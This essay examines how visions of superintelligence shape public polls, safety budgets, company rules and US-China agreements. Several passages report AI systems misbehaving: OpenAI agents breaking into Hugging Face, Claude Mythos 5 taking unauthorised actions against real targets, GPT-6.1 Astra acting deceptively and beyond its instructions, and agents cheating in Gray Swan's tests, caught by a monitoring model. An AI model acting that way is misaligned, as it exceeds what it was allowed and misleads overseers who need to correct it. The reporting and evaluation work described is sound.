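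Nationality may matter less than profession. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. That 39-point gap is nearly as wide as the 47-point gap between the Chinese and American publics on whether AI products do more good than harm. The American public agrees with AI companies more about how soon superhuman AI will arrive than about how beneficial it will be. In a Future of Life Institute survey, 49% of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years, and two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards.

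### Changing the story and changing the question

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to settle whether visions change opinions, but an experiment can do so by randomly assigning people to different stories. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. Researchers showed one group five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about present dangers such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the content they read. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance so they could not choose hypotheses after seeing the results.

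Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. This counts against O'Sullivan's argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, though O'Sullivan was writing about lawmakers, who have limited time and may have to choose between the two. The experiments measured people's worries soon after they read the headlines, and nobody presented opposing arguments. Outside the experiments, people may also hear a president call the same warning a hoax.

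Small changes in a poll's question can have larger effects on support for regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a ban on more powerful AI and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. The institute campaigns for regulation, but the comparison is useful because the same voters answered both questions. A poll that asks only whether people support one proposal therefore tends to exaggerate how firmly they want it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a result from such a poll, about a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

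Mentioning rival countries seems to matter even more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. In a Public First poll for Politico two weeks earlier, only 43% of Americans would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, and 37% preferred to take risks to keep the American lead, according to Sputnik. In the same poll, 78% saw some risk that AI would destroy humanity.

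If this comparison is sound, the race narrative does little to calm people but makes them willing to give up less for safety. Amodei reasons similarly. However, the two polls asked about different safety measures. Only a poll that gave each wording to a random half of the same sample could show how much the rival affects people's answers.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views within a day, according to Hopkins (2026), *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of the warning. He put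 the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

These warnings contradicted the vision of both the companies and the White House, and they came from people with little obvious reason to exaggerate. Amodei then published an essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace. Ten days later, Trump called such fears a hoax in his speech at the United Nations.

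In an online poll of Americans by Public First between 13 and 15 September, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and another 46% saw a large or moderate risk, according to Sputnik. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in American alarm, but Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives a matching figure of about two-thirds. In the same poll, 48% supported a pause in building more advanced systems and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own and wanted to slow development without stopping it. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September, the day of Trump's speech. By 8 October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC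 had found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

These figures measure opinion only after the warnings, so they cannot by themselves show that the warnings changed it. Americans were already uneasy. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March.

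Quinnipiac's question was about daily life and Coxon's warning was not, so the warnings may still have raised the fear of extinction. In the September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But by then the public had also heard about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no poll can separate the effect of the break-in from the effect of Coxon's resignation.

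Fear that AI might end humanity has become partisan in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

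Trump's optimism about AI could explain why conservatives did not follow liberals in growing more worried. It could also explain why liberals did, since they may distrust a technology that he promotes. The news each side reads probably contributes too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of coverage in six countries, found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasise different risks and describe them in politicised language. Even so, 44% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity, despite the president's assurances that nobody need worry.

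The public also distrusts the companies on both sides of the argument. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most Americans seem to accept that AI is dangerous but not to trust the reluctant guardians whom O'Sullivan described. Americans were also more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing it (33%). That ranking is closer to the White House's June 2026 order, which dealt with hackers, than to Coxon's warning.

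## How visions affect safety spending and company rules

A government or company's safety spending and the releases it gives up are better evidence of how seriously it takes the danger of superintelligence than its warnings, which require no sacrifice. Britain and Anthropic both warn often and do more for safety than most. Elon Musk has also warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, but his company xAI has some of the worst safety ratings in the industry.

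### What governments spend

Governments account for safety spending in different ways, so the figures below don't all cover the same things. Most date from 2024 and 2025, and the conversions to US dollars are approximate.

| Body | Money | What the figure includes | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | $88 million a year (£66 million) | The institute's staff, testing and research | More than 100 technical staff |
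| United States: CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2024 | What Congress allowed for the institute that became CAISI; no military research or science grants | No comparable figure |
| European Union: AI Office | $10.5 million in all (€9.08 million) | Outside contracts for safety testing; no salaries | More than 125, most of them on other work |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | No comparable figure | A government technology agency hosts it | About 30, with a long-term target of about 200 |
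| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | No comparable figure | A state research institute hosts it | About 30 planned at its launch in 2024 |
| China: CnAISDA | No comparable figure | Member institutions pay their own costs | Members' own researchers |

On these figures, Britain spends almost nine times as much as the United States, although its economy is about an eighth of the size. The real gap is smaller, because the American figure leaves out military research and the National Science Foundation's grants. In 2023 the foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy together offered $20 million for research on safe machine learning.

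Britain also pays for alignment research directly. AISI started a grant programme, the Alignment Project, with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million), and AISI announced the first 60 grants. Some of the money comes from companies, including OpenAI, so the British state is paying less than the total.

British spending has followed the British vision fairly closely. Sunak's government put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI in the same year that he warned of losing control of "super intelligence". The funding survived a change of government and Kyle's renaming of the institute, so the vision had the institutional support that Jasanoff's definition requires. The money funds research, but AISI cannot demand access to a model. The EU, by contrast, spends little on testing and makes companies pay for their own. It would rank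 well below Britain by budget but above it by legal duties.

Chinese safety work is harder to see in budgets, and the *Qiushi* warning about human survival has no published budget behind it. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety in China, found in 2025 that the number of Chinese technical papers on the safety of advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. This is good evidence of growing interest among scientists, but papers cost little compared with testing a frontier model.

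Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that more countries have state-backed safety institutes, but that the infrastructure for responsible AI is not keeping pace with AI use. Companies can move more people in a few months than a government institute employs. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, and in November it was moving more than 100 other employees from building models to making them safer. Amodei has suggested that Congress could empower CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when companies must pause training. With a budget similar to its 2024 one, CAISI would depend on the companies for most of its evidence.

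### What outside ratings can show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of companies. Seven reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their grades. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who had warned about superintelligence in the *People's Daily*.

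Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. In existential safety, the area that matters most for superintelligence, the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed.

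Companies earn part of their grade in the index by warning about AI risk. The reviewers marked Mistral down because its leaders play down or dismiss the risks of frontier AI, so the link between warnings and good grades is partly built in. But the link doesn't depend only on the area that covers warnings, because Anthropic led five of the six areas. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute that selected the reviewers campaigns on AI risk.

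Testing what models do avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) in early December to publish how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one way to measure cheating. Testers count an agent as cheating if it goes outside the task's permitted scope or breaks the rules, and a second model reads the complete record of the agent's reasoning and actions to find such cases. The second model may miss some, so the institute treats its results as minimum estimates.

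| Company | What its leader says about danger | Safety Index, July 2026 | Cheating in Gray Swan's tests, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns often and in detail | C+, first | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | Warns, within an optimistic vision | C, second | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | Warns, and would welcome a slower pace | C, third | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
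| xAI | Has warned of extinction | F, seventh | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |
| Mistral | Rejects the idea of AGI | F, last | No figure |

Google's two models differ more in cheating rate than Anthropic's model and OpenAI's do, so a model's cheating rate is a poor guide to its company's vision. The tracker also measures agents in tests, and a company could score well on it while taking large risks with unreleased models. Still, neither measure supports the idea that a leader's alarm is enough to ensure strong safety practices. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and xAI ranked below Alibaba, whose chief executive named no dangers when he promised superintelligence.

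Concordia AI made a better comparison of Chinese and Western products for its 2025 monitoring report, running the same public tests on 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe. The tests measured both what a model could do in dangerous fields, such as cyberattacks and biology, and how well its safeguards held. This is fairer to Chinese developers than comparing policy documents, because they have never written most of them. But the tests covered released models, and the danger of self-improvement arises before release.

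### Anthropic turns a warning into a rule

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company feared that models would soon be able to help terrorists or act against their makers, so the policy tied safeguards to what models could do. If a model crossed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it defined the next level in detail but left the later ones mostly blank until it knew more.

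In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready. A footnote allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

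The rule did change what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic with similar frameworks within months of its framework's publication, and California, New York and the EU later made such documents compulsory.

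On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy that dropped the threshold and the implied promise to pause.

| | Before 24 February 2026 | Since then |
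|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied duty to pause, with an exception | Free to pause, but bound to only in special cases |
| Automated AI research | Threshold at an entry-level researcher's work; Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | Threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress; Anthropic must pursue a list of safety projects |
| Protection against theft by states | A commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
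| Safeguards against biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3, kept as a minimum |
| Reports to the public | Mostly about individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before a longer laboratory trial ended. The company also warned that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that judged defending a model against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

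Anthropic's other reason was political. It wrote that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that governments had been slow to act on safety. The national vision of winning thus affected a company's rule. The administration never ordered Anthropic to drop its promise, but it made the promise harder to keep by declining to bind competitors. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

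Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more fully that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise in advance because it expected that keeping it would become unbearable.

### Did the rewrite make things worse?

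In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Some also conclude that laboratories' safety commitments are worthless. The promise had helped Anthropic's reputation, and the company did little to tell people how much the exception weakened that promise.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they had a similar reaction at first but became more favourable. They argue that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that can proceed either way has less reason to hide the risk. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old rule, and would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it will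 not keep.

They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Their preference for honesty is persuasive as a reason to drop a false promise rather than keep it, but less so as a defence of the outcome. A promise can restrain a company that would rather not keep it, and Anthropic would have lost staff and trust by breaking this one in public.

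Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built a model that can automate top-level research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second is when every competitor that will soon have such a model can make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match that case. Neither condition holds in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation the race narrative describes and the one in which a pause would matter most.

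The wording of the new research threshold could soon matter as well. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a whole, not in its researchers' productivity. By October, METR had found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate was very uncertain. The old threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had made the risks acceptable, but under the new one METR and Anthropic can disagree about whether a doubling has happened, as they did in July.

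The winter rewrite also removed all mention of cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as an ability under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason. That July, its model Claude Mythos 5 embarrassed the company by taking unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet during a British test.

### The pauses of 2026 and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American companies, then paused some training, though neither had a firm duty to do so. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI also installed a monitoring system that alerts staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert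 in that time.

This was a reversal for OpenAI, which, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not private companies acting alone. OpenAI's own framework did have some effect. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards before release, and OpenAI described those it had added.

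On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks and more likely to take unauthorised actions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more deceptive than earlier models. Those faults are dangerous together because a model that exceeds its instructions and hides it is hard to correct.

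Jackson gives OpenAI considerable credit but thinks a private company should not make the decision. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and announced the result. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already asked it to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group. The timing may have helped OpenAI politically, since AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. Even so, shelving a finished model is a stronger commitment than signing a document, because OpenAI had paid to train the model and customers were waiting for it.

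After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It cheated the least of the models in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the extra work made a difference, although these were not the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

Anthropic followed on 30 November by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei described the decision as precautionary and said no incident had prompted it. He also proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. *Anthropic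 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access to its models.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese companies have made promises too, though mostly as a group. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the industry ministry. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on the safety of advanced AI. The alliance issued an expanded version in July 2025.

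None of these promises requires a company to stop development if a model reaches a certain capability. A signatory can keep them all and still train any model it likes, so they resemble good manufacturing rules more than the capability thresholds in American frameworks. This fits a vision of AI as a tool for industry.

Zhipu went further in 2024 by signing the Seoul commitments, which call for each company to publish a safety framework that sets out when it would stop developing or deploying a model. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Zhipu by June 2026, more than a year after the agreed deadline. The institute's reviewers were also still asking for a full framework from Mistral, a French company that signed the same commitments, so failure to meet them is not limited to Chinese companies.

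The institute's reviewers said Chinese companies showed "complete passivity" by leaving existential safety to the government. That judgement partly reflects the index's scoring, which gives most credit to companies that bind themselves. Chinese companies have less reason to write their own rules because the regulator inspects models before their public release. But those inspections don't cover unreleased models, which leaves a real gap in safety rules on self-improvement.

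The gap between countries is also closing. The Independent reported that Chinese companies received the lowest grades in the December 2025 index. By July 2026, Alibaba and Zhipu had moved ahead of xAI and Mistral, and one company each from the United States, China and Europe had received failing grades. By then, the four highest-ranked companies, all American-owned, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

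Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat, but Anthropic was also following an existing industry practice. In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

### Constraint or licence

Fear of superintelligence may restrain companies, but it may also give them a reason to build it before someone worse does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

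The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence of restraint. Anthropic named a danger, set a threshold for it and built protections it would otherwise have had less reason to build. It has kept those protections since the rewrite. The shelving of Astra, the training pauses and the reassignment of engineers are also evidence of restraint. A company that treated its warnings purely as marketing would not have needed to scrap a finished product or let METR criticise it in public.

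The rewritten policy fits the other reading better. Anthropic withdrew its promise because of the race, as its models approached the point where the promise might apply. The delays since then have lasted weeks, while a single training run can take three months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the November delay, so investors evidently did not expect it to hurt the company much. They may have thought a safer product would sell better, or that only a company in a comfortable position could risk waiting.

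Accidents explain the timing of the summer pauses better than either reading does. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about loss of control for years without stopping any training over it, but both stopped within weeks of their agents attacking real systems. Both were also preparing to sell shares, and a second break-in could have been very expensive. Their visions may have affected how they responded, because a company that already had a name for the danger, staff who studied it and an evaluator to call could respond in days. xAI had warnings from Musk but, according to the index, little of this preparation.

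Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions each company makes as it goes. OpenAI now agrees in principle. It has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards work at each limit before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not specified the first limit or how developers would pass it. Anthropic has promised its own proposal on the pace of research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). By then, Anthropic will also have to decide whether to extend its delay, and its rivals will have had six weeks to catch up.

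## How visions affect willingness to make international agreements

A country that restrains its own AI companies may let other countries catch up, the same risk Anthropic takes by delaying. An international agreement could reduce that risk, but only if governments want one. Whether they do depends largely on how much they think the first country to build superintelligence would gain and how likely they think a rushed attempt is to end in disaster. Leaders get both beliefs from their visions of superintelligence.

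### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to develop superintelligence cautiously or fast. (The numbers here are invented.) Success is worth 100 in total, shared between them, and a disaster leaves both with 0. If both are cautious, they share the gains equally and run a 5% risk of disaster, so each can expect 95% of 50, or 47.5.

Suppose the total gains are worth 100 and a disaster would wipe them out. If one country goes fast while the other is cautious, the fast one takes 90% of the gains and the risk of disaster is 20%. The fast country can then expect 80% of 90, or 72, and the cautious one 80% of 10, or 8. If both go fast, they split the gains evenly and the risk rises to 40%, so each can expect 60% of 50, or 30.

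With these numbers, each country does better by going fast, whatever the other does. It gets 72 instead of 47.5 if the other country is cautious, and 30 instead of 8 if the other also goes fast. Both countries therefore race and get 30 each, although they would have got 47.5 each if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome changes if the countries believe that disaster is much more likely, or that being first is worth much less.

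| | Winner takes most | Disaster is likely | Gains are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a lone fast country | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Risk if one country is fast | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Risk if both are fast | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Both cautious | 47.5 each | 47.5 each | 47.5 each |
| One fast, one cautious | 72 and 8 | 36 and 4 | 44 and 36 |
| Both fast | 30 each | 10 each | 30 each |
| Best choice | Fast, whatever the other does | The same as the other | Cautious, whatever the other does |

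If disaster is likely, a country that goes fast alone can expect a payoff of only 36, so it does better to be cautious as long as the other country is. But if the other goes fast, going fast too brings 10 instead of 4. When disaster is likely, an assurance can therefore be enough, because neither country gains by breaking its word if the other keeps its own. The countries don't need to trust each other much, since caution is the better choice once each thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance that the other will be cautious.

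If countries share the gains, caution is the better choice even against a country that races, and they don't need a treaty. With a 20% risk, neither of two cautious countries has a reason to speed up unless it could expect more than about 59% of the gains by doing so alone.

Analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) that the race between the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff". If both governments think disaster is likely, distrust is the main obstacle to an agreement. If both think the winner takes most of the gains, even complete trust would not help, because each would speed up if it knew the other was being cautious, so an agreement would need inspectors. Suppose that catching a cheating country early lets the other speed up too, which reduces the cheating country's payoff from 72 to 30. Cheating would then be worse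 than complying only if inspectors caught it early enough more than 58% of the time.

The two governments may also disagree about how much of the gains the winner would take. If American leaders expect 90% and Chinese leaders expect 55%, the Americans go fast and the Chinese stay cautious, and each side thinks its choice is best whatever the other does. The world then runs a 20% risk of disaster because of what American leaders believe, and those leaders see no reason to sign an agreement.

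### Who believes which numbers

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the winner of the race to superintelligence will take most of the gains. He expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons (chapter "The Free World Must Prevail"). Trump said in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026). He also calls forecasts of catastrophe a hoax. Anyone who shares his view that the gain from winning is very large and the risk is small has no reason to want to slow down.

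China's planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, whose inventors gained a great deal but did not keep most of the benefit. That comparison is close to the version of the game in which the gains are shared. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, addresses the same question with a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. In the game, the ways countries gain or lose power decide whether the first country to develop AGI gets something like 90% or 55% of the gains, so they matter more than how fast either country is moving.

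Willingness to make agreements also depends on how much safety measures would slow a country down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If so, a country could take precautions without falling behind, and its rival would gain little by skipping them. This is more plausible for tests and incident reports than for a pause of several months.

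The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, teams of differing ability each decide how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team that finishes first builds the AI. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad each team thinks it would be for a rival to win. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it considers it as good as its own.

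When the teams know each other's abilities, the chance that the leading team's AI is safe equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. Ability is measured so that taking full precautions sets a team back by one unit. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance falls to 20%, because the second team will risk almost anything to win and the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

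This result partly supports Amodei, who wants tighter chip controls so that America has room to slow down. A larger lead makes the leader safer, but the controls help only if they don't make the two countries much more afraid of each other's success. If the controls increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of a safe outcome would drop from 40% to 30%.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that learns it is just behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Inspectors would therefore do more good by reporting how careful a country is than by reporting how advanced it is. But the model has no treaties and its teams choose their precautions only once, whereas real governments can watch each other, respond and bargain.

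### What governments have signed

Attempts at agreement since 2025 differ a great deal in who took part but very little in what they require.

| Text or meeting | Who joined | Who did not | Duties it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, India and France | United States, Britain | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 100,000 individuals | The heads of the leading AI companies | None |
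| London scientists' statement, April 2026 | Scientists from China and Western countries | Governments, which were not parties to it | None |
| Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026 | United States, China | No other country took part | None; China announced a dialogue |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China and 29 other countries | United States | Setting up the organisation |
| G20 innovation ministers' statement, September 2026 | Members including the United States and China | Nobody at the meeting dissented | None |
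| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | United States, China | No other country took part | A political promise to open a channel for incidents |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | United States, China | No other country took part | By the American account, a promise to involve people in major military actions |
| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | Nobody yet | Trump opposes global rules | None yet |

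The declaration that closed the Paris summit called for open, inclusive, sustainable and safe AI. British officials refused to sign because they thought it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American government also refused and gave no detailed reason, but in his speech at the summit, Vance had attacked heavy regulation and warned against working with authoritarian governments.

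The American vision of AI explains the refusal to sign better than the game does. The declaration was not binding and signing it would not have slowed any company, so the game cannot explain why the US refused. But an administration that presents AI as a contest to win gives something up by endorsing even a nonbinding text about inclusion and restraint.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published that October, goes much further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Yao, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. None of the heads of the leading American laboratories signed.

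The signatories think disaster is likely. Assurance can work in that situation, but only if both governments share this belief, and the statement contains no plan for checking compliance with a ban if only one does.

### The London scientists

From 17 to 19 April 2026, Bengio, Yao and other scientists met at the Royal Society in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their signed statement in English and Chinese. Tsinghua AIR has an interest in the meeting because its founding dean, Zhang Yaqin, helped start the series.

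The scientists concentrated on attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. They predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states had before, and that biological weapons would follow more slowly. They asked governments and developers to agree, in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. They also recommended that countries require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate these measures.

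Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the later risks for which the cyberattacks should serve as a warning. Focusing on cyberattacks was probably sensible. A hacker who shuts down hospitals threatens both countries, whichever has the better models, and they can cooperate against him without either giving up its place in the AI race. An agreement to slow down self-improving AI, however, would directly affect who wins that race.

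Governments have since moved in the direction the scientists wanted, but without the legal compact. Trump's June 2026 order provides for voluntary testing of models' hacking abilities before release. The scientists may have had little influence on this, because Anthropic had just given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, and officials in both capitals had noticed.

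### Trump and Xi, from Beijing to Shenzhen

Mythos changed China's interests before Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. This gave Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse, escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it is likely to pursue both guardrails and faster deployment.

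The Chinese and US governments described the May Trump-Xi summit differently. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no date for it, and a week later Washington had not issued a similar statement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed working together on safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip controls, the subject that matters most to China.

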